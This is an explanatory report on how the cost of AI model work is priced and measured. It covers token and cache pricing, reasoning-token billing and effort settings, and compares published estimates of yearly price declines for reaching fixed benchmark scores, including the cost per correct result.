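# The Falling Cost of AI Capabilities: How It Is Measured and Who Gains Access

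## How AI work is priced

Buying a piece of work from an AI system, such as an answer to an exam question or a repair to a computer program, costs less each year. Once one system can do the work, cheaper systems often match it within months. Researchers' estimates of how fast the price falls range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year. Much of that spread arises because the studies price different things. Some track the price of a unit of text, others the price of reaching a given test score, and others the price of whichever system is best at the time. The way AI companies charge for their systems explains why these measures differ.

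### Tokens and list prices

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually parts of words. Software developers use the model over the internet and pay the provider per million tokens. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more. In November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model released that September, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest language model among OpenAI's flagships, cost a hundredth as much.

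These are list prices, and they vary even for a single model. OpenAI also sold Astra at half, double and six times the standard rate under other processing tiers. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the company's most capable general model at $8 and $40, or twice that for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast.

A third price, for rereading stored text, matters when a model works as an agent, taking many steps on a task and using tools such as a command line. At every step, the software sends the model the whole history again. The provider can store a copy of that history (a cache) and charge less for reading it than for processing it afresh. For GPT-6 Astra, reading from the cache costs $1 per million tokens rather than $10, though storing the text initially costs $12.50 per million. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the cache-read price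 from $1 to $0.25. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares AI models, put the saving at about $1.40 on an average task in its test suite. At 75 cents saved per million tokens, that implies nearly 1.9 million reread tokens per task. Those tokens would have cost about $19 at the full input price, but the whole task cost $3.76.

OpenAI gives its business customers the billing rule, which amounts to this:

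token charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Cache writes and tools cost extra. A thousand web searches, for instance, cost $10. Cache writes made up 74% of the cost of running Claude Fable 5.1 in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a test of AI agents.

### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

Most leading models now write out intermediate working before they answer. Providers bill these reasoning tokens as output, although the user often cannot see them. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were the answer the user reads. A model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning may return no answer, but the customer still pays. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026)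 examined 151 test runs and found that reasoning accounted for a median 94.7% of the cost in the runs where it was switched on.

Users can influence how many tokens a model uses through an effort setting. On OpenAI's models the settings run from "none" to "max", although GPT-6 Astra does not offer "none". The price per token is the same at every setting, so the bill changes only with the number of tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra averaged $0.82 a task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum.

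More effort often improves a model's score, but a buyer cannot tell in advance whether a particular task needs it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort settings and kept everything else fixed. They then looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every setting, where extra effort could not improve the result. On these software-engineering tasks, the mean cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. Much of the increase came from input, because the agent made 28.4 calls to the model instead of 14.7 and each call resent a longer history. In the worst combination of model and benchmark, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Switching reasoning off could also raise costs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times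 as much. Each agent task ran only once per setting, so the individual figures are noisy, but *Science Prediction Universe* also found that extra effort could raise costs without improving scores. On the same task, Astra cost a median 5.3 times as much at maximum effort as at medium and scored no higher.

### One bill from start to finish

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The task was to find the probability that a lottery player who picks four numbers out of ten has won the grand prize, given that the player has won a prize. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both answered correctly, using much the same argument.

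| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Output tokens billed | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Charge for output | $0.0143 | $0.0370 |

The last row is the number of billed tokens times the price per million, divided by a million. Input adds little to the cost. At GPT-5.2's price of $1.75 per million input tokens, a 200-token prompt would add $0.00035. Gemini charged about a fifth as much per output token as GPT-5.2 but used twelve times as many, so its answer cost about 2.6 times as much.

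Such reversals are common. Chen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs on nine benchmarks, and in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%) the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Moon (2026) reports in *The Price of Thinking* that a later version of the study found reversals in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of reasoning tokens to zero and ranked the models again, 70% of the reversals disappeared. Their most extreme case, a 28-fold reversal, deserves less weight because it seems to compare a model that reasoned at length with one that was not using extended reasoning.

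Among newer models, too, a lower price per token does not always mean a lower cost per task. Claude Opus 5 launched in July 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), yet Astra costs about 30% less per coding task. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices for input and output and tied on the firm's general index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000.

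Even with a single model, the cost of answering a question is hard to predict. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 AIME problems, five times each, at the default effort setting. The median attempt cost 4 cents and the most expensive cost 53 cents. Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens could differ by a factor of 9.7 between a model's attempts at the same question. A useful cost figure is therefore an average over many attempts.

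### Benchmarks, and who runs the model

The tasks to average over come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or jobs with a rule for scoring the results. "A level of performance" then means a score on that benchmark. Some benchmarks are tiny. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions, and a year's AIME has 30. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index and defines cost per task as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The total includes the cost of failed attempts.

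Costs per task can be compared only if the tasks are the same. On 1 September 2026 the firm reported $3.76 a task and a score of 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. Eight days later it reported $7.63 and a score of 53 for the same model at the same list price, presumably because it had moved to a harder set of tasks.

The price also depends on who runs the model. Closed models such as GPT-6 Astra are sold only by their developer or its partners. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so hosting companies compete to sell the same product, and a large user can run the model itself instead. Wani and colleagues, who work for Lenovo, which sells servers for this purpose, calculated what running models this way costs. They put a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips at $1.013 million over five years, including power and maintenance, or about $0.0063 a second.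 Running Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, the server generated 44,400 tokens a second, at a cost of 14 cents per million tokens, compared with a cloud price of $3.60. Across six models, the cloud price was 2 to 26 times the cost of using the server. The calculation assumes that the server is always busy; if it were idle half the time, each token would cost twice as much.

A low price per token can be misleading because some models use more tokens to answer a question. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which covers an older generation of models, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes made them more expensive per question.

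### Three quantities in one debate

Public discussion of "the cost of AI" runs together three quantities that can move in different directions.

The fixed-performance price is the lowest price a buyer can pay for a given benchmark score on a given date. This is the price that falls so fast. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in the Intelligence Index in early September 2026 at $3.26 a task. By the end of the month, a cheaper OpenAI model came within one point of it at $0.72 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In November, that model's next version matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

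The frontier price is the price of running whichever system has the best score at the time. Each new top system is better than the last, and the price can rise. The Decoder reported that when Claude Fable 5 took first place in the index in 2026, a full run cost $9,940, compared with $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Total spending is the amount a buyer, or the whole market, pays for AI, and it depends on how much is bought as well as on the price. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 tasks a month on the best model available, at $1 each. A year later a cheaper model does the same tasks equally well for 10 cents, and the firm, finding more uses for it, runs 20,000 of them a month. It also sends 500 harder tasks a month to the new best model, at $3 each. The fixed-performance price has fallen tenfold and the frontier price has tripled, while the monthly bill has risen from $1,000 to $3,500. People looking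 at the same invoices may therefore disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper or more expensive.

### Converting between rates

Studies report price declines per quarter or per year, and as percentages or logarithms, and the same trend can look quite different in each form. If a price falls by 47% every quarter, 53% of it remains after three months and 0.53⁴, or 7.9%, remains after a year. The price has then fallen by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.079, or about 13. Economists often prefer the natural logarithm of that factor, because changes in logs over successive periods can be added together. For a 13-fold fall, the logarithm is 2.56.

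| Factor per year | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Log rate | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67-fold | 40% | 12% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| 2-fold | 50% | 16% | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 90% | 44% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| 13-fold | 92% | 47% | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| 100-fold | 99% | 68% | 4.61 | 1.8 months |
| 900-fold | 99.9% | 82% | 6.80 | 1.2 months |

Yearly percentages are the least helpful of these units for steep falls, because a 90% fall looks close to a 99% fall but leaves a price ten times higher. From here on, this report gives every rate as a factor per year, with the study's own unit in brackets where it helps.

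A rate measured over too short a period is unreliable, however it is converted. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that performance close to the best had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. If the price halved every eight days for a year, it would fall about 50 trillion-fold. Several companies released models during those eight days, so the drop does not establish a trend.

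The estimate that made the subject popular was that prices fall tenfold a year. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), tracked the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 met that threshold, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small version of Meta's Llama did so at $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also gave a figure of tenfold a year in February 2025.

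Both had a commercial interest in the claim, since a16z invests in technology companies and OpenAI sells the product. That is a reason to check the figure, and Appenzeller helped by explaining the method and conceding that developers might have trained their models on the test questions. A more serious limitation is that Appenzeller averaged the list prices of input and output tokens without counting how many tokens each model used. This mattered little when models answered almost immediately, but it would miss most of the cost of a model that writes 12,000 tokens about a lottery. The tenfold figure also describes only the price of a fixed level of performance. In the same post, Appenzeller noted that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

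## The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score

Researchers have since applied Appenzeller's approach to more tests, more models and newer prices, and their estimates of the price decline range from 1.7-fold to 900-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the researchers priced different things, but more because they tracked different scores over different periods and fitted their trends to different numbers of models.

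### How the method works

The researcher chooses a benchmark and a score, for instance 75% on GPQA Diamond. For each date, the researcher lists the models on sale that score at least that much and records the price of the cheapest. A new model changes the record only if it undercuts every earlier model that qualified, so the recorded price never rises. The researcher then plots the logarithm of the price against time and fits a straight line, whose slope is the log rate. A price that falls by the same factor each year would follow such a line exactly.

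One model may reach several scores at several prices, depending on its effort setting. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, therefore describes each model by a curve, s(x), which gives its score when the user spends x. The inverse of the curve, s⁻¹(q), is the spending needed to reach score q. The fixed-performance price at date t is the smallest such amount among all the models then on sale, and the fitted line approximates its logarithm:

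P(q, t) = the minimum of s⁻¹(q) over all models on sale at t

ln P(q, t) ≈ a − r × t

Here r is the log rate, and the price falls by a factor of e^r each year.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, has published enough data to trace one such line by hand. The target score is GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The prices blend the input and output rates.

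| Date | Cheapest model so far to score 33% or more | Its score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

A line fitted to these six prices falls about 40-fold a year, the rate Epoch published. The prices fell unevenly, by a factor of nearly 290 in the first 14 months and by less than a tenth in the next seven. Comparing only the first and last prices gives 27-fold a year, and fitting a line only to the prices through May 2024 gives 75-fold. An early version of the MIT study discussed below, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, also reports a break in the trend around May 2024, on a different benchmark. A single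 yearly rate summarizes a few large price cuts and depends on where the series begins and ends.

### From 9-fold to 900-fold

Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI published that line in March 2025, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They drew 21 lines across six benchmarks, each starting from the score of a well-known model. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, the general-knowledge test MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems, a set of short programming exercises called HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, which rates models by asking users to vote for the better of two answers.

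The price of matching the scores GPT-3.5 Turbo reached in 2023 on MMLU and HumanEval fell most slowly, by a factor of about 9 a year. The fastest fall, by a factor of about 900 a year, was in the price of matching the GPQA Diamond score of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Cottier and colleagues warned that the steepest falls were all recent and might not last.

The 900-fold figure has had a long life in public discussion, so it is worth seeing how much data lies behind it. Epoch's fitted prices for the four GPQA Diamond lines imply these rates:

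| Score to reach | Model that set it | Prices on the line | Time covered | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | 21 months | 40-fold |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 13 months | 47-fold |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | 7 months | about 900-fold |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 8 months | about 250-fold |

Raising the required score from 50% to 53% multiplies the rate of price decline by nearly 20, and raising it again to 56% cuts the rate by more than two-thirds. On a 198-question test, three percentage points is six questions, about as much as a model's score would vary by chance on a fresh set of similar questions. There is no good reason to prefer 53% to 56%, yet the choice determines whether the headline rate is 900 or 250.

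The jump at 53% comes from one model, Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft that scored exactly 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. The cheapest earlier model to score at least 53% cost $2.19. Without Phi 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have taken its place on the line within two months, and the rate would have been about 150-fold. Phi 4 also sets the final price on 9 of the study's 21 lines, so the lines are far from independent.

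This matters more if Phi 4 was better at exams than at other work. The same data offer weak evidence that it was. Phi 4 does not appear on the line for GPT-4o's level on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, but it may be missing only because it had not been rated. The price on that line falls about 180-fold a year. Training on the test questions or similar ones can make a cheap model look like a substitute for an expensive one when it is a substitute only on that test. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that leaving out suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models but shifted the estimated price trend by a factor of 1.6 a year.

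Prices clearly fell. Even the slowest of the 21 lines shows a ninefold fall per year, and GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond became about 300 times cheaper per token in under two years. But the rates vary so widely that one based on four prices over seven months should not be relied on heavily.

### Pricing the whole test

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2026) priced complete benchmark runs instead. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, as recorded by Epoch, by the lowest price any provider was charging at the time, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' web pages. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, the paper had 138 prices covering 93 models, while Cottier and colleagues had four to six prices per line.

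With so many models, there was no need to pick a threshold. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one equation to each benchmark:

ln(cost of the run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale towards the top, so that going from 50% to 55% counts as 0.20 and going from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75. It was chosen because earlier research suggests that scores rise with the logarithm of computing effort in the middle of the range and flatten out as they approach 100%. The term in b accounts for the extra cost of a better score, so c is the yearly change in log cost between models with equal scores. For GPQA Diamond, c is about −1.67, which means that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

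That figure covers only the cost-performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model if an earlier one had scored higher for less money, reasoning that a price-conscious buyer would ignore it. They also applied the equation to every model they had. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | Fall per year, frontier models | Prices | Fall per year, all models | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
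| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 53 | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) | 135 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 42 | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) | 109 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | 13 | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) | 21 |

A factor below 1 means that the price rose. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to computer programs, therefore runs from an annual price rise of almost half to an annual 32-fold fall. The estimate is based on only 13 prices. It also uses current rates for reread text, a large part of the bill on this test, because historical rates were not available. Prices clearly fell for science and mathematics, but these data are not enough to show whether they fell for software repair.

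Prices fall faster on the frontier than across the market as a whole. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because developers also build models for speed or for abilities the benchmark does not test. Chance may also contribute, because a model can reach the frontier through a lucky run on a short test, and the method keeps lucky models while discarding unlucky ones of the same quality. The two columns are probably best read as a range, with attentive buyers near the higher figure and careless ones near the lower.

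Fitting one equation per benchmark also assumes that every score gets cheaper at the same rate. The paper tests this by sorting GPQA Diamond results into bands by score and fitting a separate line to the cheapest models in each. The price of the highest band fell 31-fold a year, and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. The band from 40% to 60% had no good fit because its price dropped suddenly at one point rather than declining steadily. As a result, few buyers saw prices fall at the 5.3-fold average rate.

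Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found slower price declines than Cottier and colleagues. They counted tokens, and newer models use more of them. They started in April 2024, so they missed the first years of the market. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. In Epoch's data, the fastest declines that Cottier and colleagues found began in 2024, so the late start explains little. Token counts matter for the models of 2025, but they cannot have distorted the older trend lines much, since the models on those lines wrote little or no hidden reasoning. The number of models looks like the strongest reason, given how much Phi 4 alone changes a trend line with only four points.

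### Prices for coding

WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, fills part of the gap left by SWE-bench Verified. A model writes code for each problem, gets feedback on how well the code worked and tries again, for five rounds. In mid-2023 GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task. By 2025 Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, reached the same score for 0.14 cents a task, less than 1/400 of the cost. Across all score levels from 5% to 55%, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, a roughly 65-fold drop per year.

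The estimate depends on the method used to fit the line. Ordinary regression, which treats the dates as exact and attributes all the scatter to price, gives 33-fold a year. Reverse regression, which attributes the scatter to the dates, gives 146-fold. The 65-fold figure comes from a compromise between the two. On a second set of coding exercises, Aider Polyglot, which has little more than a year of results, ordinary regression gives 31-fold, the compromise about 365-fold and reverse regression about 3,200-fold. The methods agree when the points lie close to a line, but with more scatter the yearly rate may depend as much on the choice of method as on how prices changed.

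The 65-fold estimate may also be too high because the analysis applied prices from the summer of 2025, when the tests took place, to the models' release dates. Closed models rarely change price after launch, so this introduces little error for them. But hosts may well have charged more for the open-weight models when they were new, which would make their launch prices look too low. Still, even the lowest of the three WeirdML estimates is well above the 4.7-fold central estimate for SWE-bench Verified and falls just outside that study's very wide interval.

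### Thirteenfold a year

The best-known recent estimate also comes from Epoch AI. In *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report written with Luke Emberson, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 (47% a quarter). The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Like the work of Gundlach and colleagues, it measures the cost of answering questions rather than the price of a token, but it returns to score thresholds. For each score and date, it uses the cheapest way to reach that score, which might be a large model at low effort or a small one that runs for longer.

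The average rate of price decline differs by subject. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell faster for mathematics than for science. Their intervals for the two subjects overlap, but the agreement between the studies makes the difference more believable. Prices do not always fall steadily within a subject. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the price of a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed for a long time before dropping sharply in mid-2026.

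The price of reaching a benchmark score falls more slowly as the score ages. When a model first reaches a score, the price is falling at a rate of 75-fold a year (66% a quarter). Two years later, it is falling at 4.7-fold a year (32% a quarter). Roodman and Bye describe this as falling half as fast, since 32 is about half of 66. In natural logs, the annual rate drops from 4.32 to 1.55, so the later rate is closer to a third of the earlier one. If the slowdown is steady, the price of a newly reached score would fall nearly 40-fold in the first year and about 9-fold in the second.

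That pattern accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. Higher scores have usually been reached more recently, so the gap between the 31-fold and 1.7-fold bands in the MIT study may reflect age as much as difficulty. The 900-fold line in the earlier Epoch study covers only the first seven months after a level was reached, while the 9-fold lines cover a year and a half. Researchers who use the method correctly will therefore find much steeper price falls if they track new levels for short periods than if they track old levels for long ones.

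The 13-fold average is closer than it looks to the 5.3-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond. Thirteen lies outside their interval for science but well inside the one for mathematics. The Epoch report also runs to mid-2026, so it includes several large price cuts that came after the MIT data end. Roodman and Bye ask readers not to treat their numbers as exact.

### The 725-fold example

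Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could reach that score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, could reach it for $0.0004 a question. They report a 725-fold fall in price (the rounded prices here give 750).

The 725-fold price drop over 1.49 years is equivalent to about 83-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 46-fold in that time, and Luna would have cost about two-thirds of a cent per question. The example is therefore unusually steep, with a total drop about sixteen times as large as the average rate would produce.

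The model at the starting point was probably o3-mini. Roodman and Bye call it o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025, and TechSpot and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeat the name. But OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on that day, and Epoch AI's own list of models dates o3 to 16 April 2025. If the 30 cents does belong to o3, the fall took fifteen and a half months and the yearly rate doubles to about 167-fold.

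The example's end point almost certainly uses the reduced price of GPT-5.6 Luna. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of the model, which was already on sale, by 80% on 30 July 2026, just under 18 months after 31 January 2025. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026), gives the new price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.0004 pays for at most 330 output tokens, enough for a short answer with very little reasoning. At the old output price of $6, it would have paid for fewer than 70, even before counting the cost of the question itself.

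The day before the cut, the same answers would have cost five times as much, and the price would have fallen 145-fold since January 2025. That one cut lowered the price as much as the average trend does in seven and a half months. Fixed-performance prices usually fall in sudden steps like this, so a comparison will overstate the speed of the decline if it ends just after a cut and understate it if it ends just before one.

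The price has probably fallen again since. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that the model also scored higher than its predecessor. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, reports that the cost per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index fell about 30-fold over the previous year.

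Further up the scale, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's index score a couple of months later at about 15% of the cost per task. That 6.7-fold fall happened over too short a period to give a yearly rate, but it fits the finding that prices fall fastest just after a model reaches a new level.

### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye compare the 13-fold rate with how quickly four older technologies got cheaper. By their account, AI is getting cheaper 4 times faster than DNA sequencing did, 6 times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity.

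"Times faster" here is a ratio of log rates. Batteries show how it works. TechSpot gives their fall as about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024. The logarithm of 100 is 4.61, which over 33 years comes to 0.14 a year. For AI the log rate is 2.56, and 2.56 ÷ 0.14 is about 18. Put another way, batteries took 33 years to become 100 times cheaper, and at 13-fold a year a given AI score would take less than two. The ratio does not mean that battery prices fell by 13 ÷ 18 of anything. Working backwards from the published ratios gives the yearly falls:

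| Technology | Period of the data | AI's speed relative to it | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | over two decades | 4 times | 1.9-fold (47%) |
| Computing | 1940 to 2001 | 6 times | 1.5-fold (35%) |
| Lithium batteries | 1991 to 2024 | 18 times | 1.15-fold (13%) |
| Electricity | the century to 1973 | 54 times | 1.05-fold (5%) |

DNA sequencing fell 47% a year and AI falls 47% a quarter, which is where the factor of 4 comes from.

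The comparison sets three years of detailed AI data against records that span decades. A long average includes both slow and fast periods, and AI may be in a fast period now. Roodman and Bye sometimes refer to five years, but their evidence for the period before 2023 is coarser. The computing series ends in 2001.

The goods also differ. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same good in 1900 and 1970, but a score of 75% on a science test is a proxy for something buyers want, and a cheaper model with the same score may be a worse product in ways the test does not measure. Nils Lehr, commenting on the summary, also objected that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users rather than an improvement in technology.

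The ranking would not change with the 5.3-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond, or with the 4.7-fold rate for two-year-old levels. AI would still be getting cheaper 2.6 and 2.4 times as fast as DNA sequencing, respectively. The lead nearly vanishes only on a different kind of measure, Zhu's hedonic index, which covers the whole market and not just the cheapest way to reach a score. That index falls about twofold a year, much the same as DNA sequencing. The claim that AI has outpaced every earlier technology is therefore fairly safe for someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but much less so for the average customer.

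### The estimates side by side

The estimates differ in which prices they track and for how long, and those two columns matter as much as the rate. The brackets give 90% intervals for the MIT study and the spread between regression methods for the two coding benchmarks.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | A million tokens, at a fixed MMLU score | 2021 to 2024 | 10- to 12-fold |
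| Cottier and colleagues | A million tokens, at a fixed score on six benchmarks | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| WeirdML | A coding task | mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 65-fold (33 to 146) |
| Aider Polyglot | A coding exercise | about a year, to 2025 | 365-fold (31 to 3,200) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | A full run of GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) |
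| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | A full run of a mock AIME | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software | A full run of SWE-bench Verified | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) |
| Roodman, average | A question, on five benchmarks | 2023 to mid-2026 | 13-fold |
| Roodman, newly reached scores | A question, on five benchmarks | 2023 to mid-2026 | 75-fold |
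| Roodman, two years later | A question, on five benchmarks | 2023 to mid-2026 | 4.7-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | An Intelligence Index task | year to August 2026 | about 30-fold |
| Artificial Analysis | An Intelligence Index task, at GPT-6 Astra's score | September to November 2026 | 6.7-fold in total; too short for a yearly rate |

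## The cost of a correct, finished result

The benchmark studies measure what it costs for a model with a high enough average score to make one attempt at answering a question or completing a test. A buyer wants a correct answer that is ready to use. Getting one may take several attempts, and someone may have to check each of them.

### Paying for failed attempts

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 20% of the time. The buyer needs five attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $0.50. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turned this reasoning into a general measure. For a model m and a problem p:

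cost per correct result = C(m, p) ÷ R(m, p)

Here C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability R, regardless of earlier results, the first success takes 1 ÷ R attempts on average. A model that never solves the problem has an infinite cost per correct result, however cheap its tokens are.

Including the cost of failed runs can change which agent is cheaper. *AgentBetta* (2026) tested a coding agent of that name against an established one, SWE-agent, on eight tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. AgentBetta's model costs were 76% lower, but it succeeded in only one of its 16 runs, while SWE-agent succeeded in 12. AgentBetta therefore cost about 2.8 times as much per success, though this ratio is very rough because AgentBetta succeeded only once.

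### The cheapest of all models and a human expert

Erol and colleagues also define a frontier version of the measure. For each problem, it is the lowest cost per correct result among all available models and a human expert:

frontier cost = the smaller of (the lowest C ÷ R of any model) and (the expert's fee)

Including the expert keeps a problem's frontier cost finite when no model can solve it. A benchmark's frontier cost is the average across its problems.

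The study tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025 on three types of task: simple arithmetic, knowledge-based questions, and hard mathematics. Each model made eight attempts at up to 128 questions per benchmark. Erol and colleagues estimated the expert's cost by multiplying the time a question takes by the hourly pay of someone qualified to answer it. They used the top of each pay range and assumed that the expert is always right. The last two columns give the best result for a single model with the expert as a fallback.

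| Benchmark | Expert's fee per question | Lowest cost per correct result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.01 to $0.02 | $0.00005 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $2 to $3.50 | $0.11 | o3-mini |
| BBQ (questions about social bias) | $0.10 | $0.006 | GPT-4o |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | $58 | $8.07 | o1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $7 to $12 | $0.21 | DeepSeek-R1 |
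| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | $9 to $20 | $2.03 | o3-mini |

A small model was cheapest for addition because almost every model got the sums right. On the AIME, o3-mini cost roughly 90 times as much per attempt as Llama 3.1 8B but was still better value. 77% of its answers were correct, compared with 12.5% of Llama's.

Nearly all of the $2.03 for the AIME goes to a human expert. An attempt by o3-mini cost about 2 cents, or around 3 cents per correct answer. But the AIME set has 30 problems, and paying an expert $20 each for three of them adds $2.00 to the average. When Erol and colleagues kept the same model but substituted Indian wages, the expert's fee fell to $4.55 and the average fell from $2.03 to $0.49.

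The expert's fee also affects the trend. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve to the frontier cost as new models came out. The cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024, equivalent to yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold. These yearly rates are extrapolated from about nine months of data and apply only to the part of the cost above the curve's floor. The frontier cost probably fell mainly because new models solved problems that had previously needed the expert. As long as one problem in ten needs a $20 expert, cheaper tokens cannot bring the average below $2. This would explain why the AIME figure is so much lower than the 11.7-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for a fixed score on similar problems.

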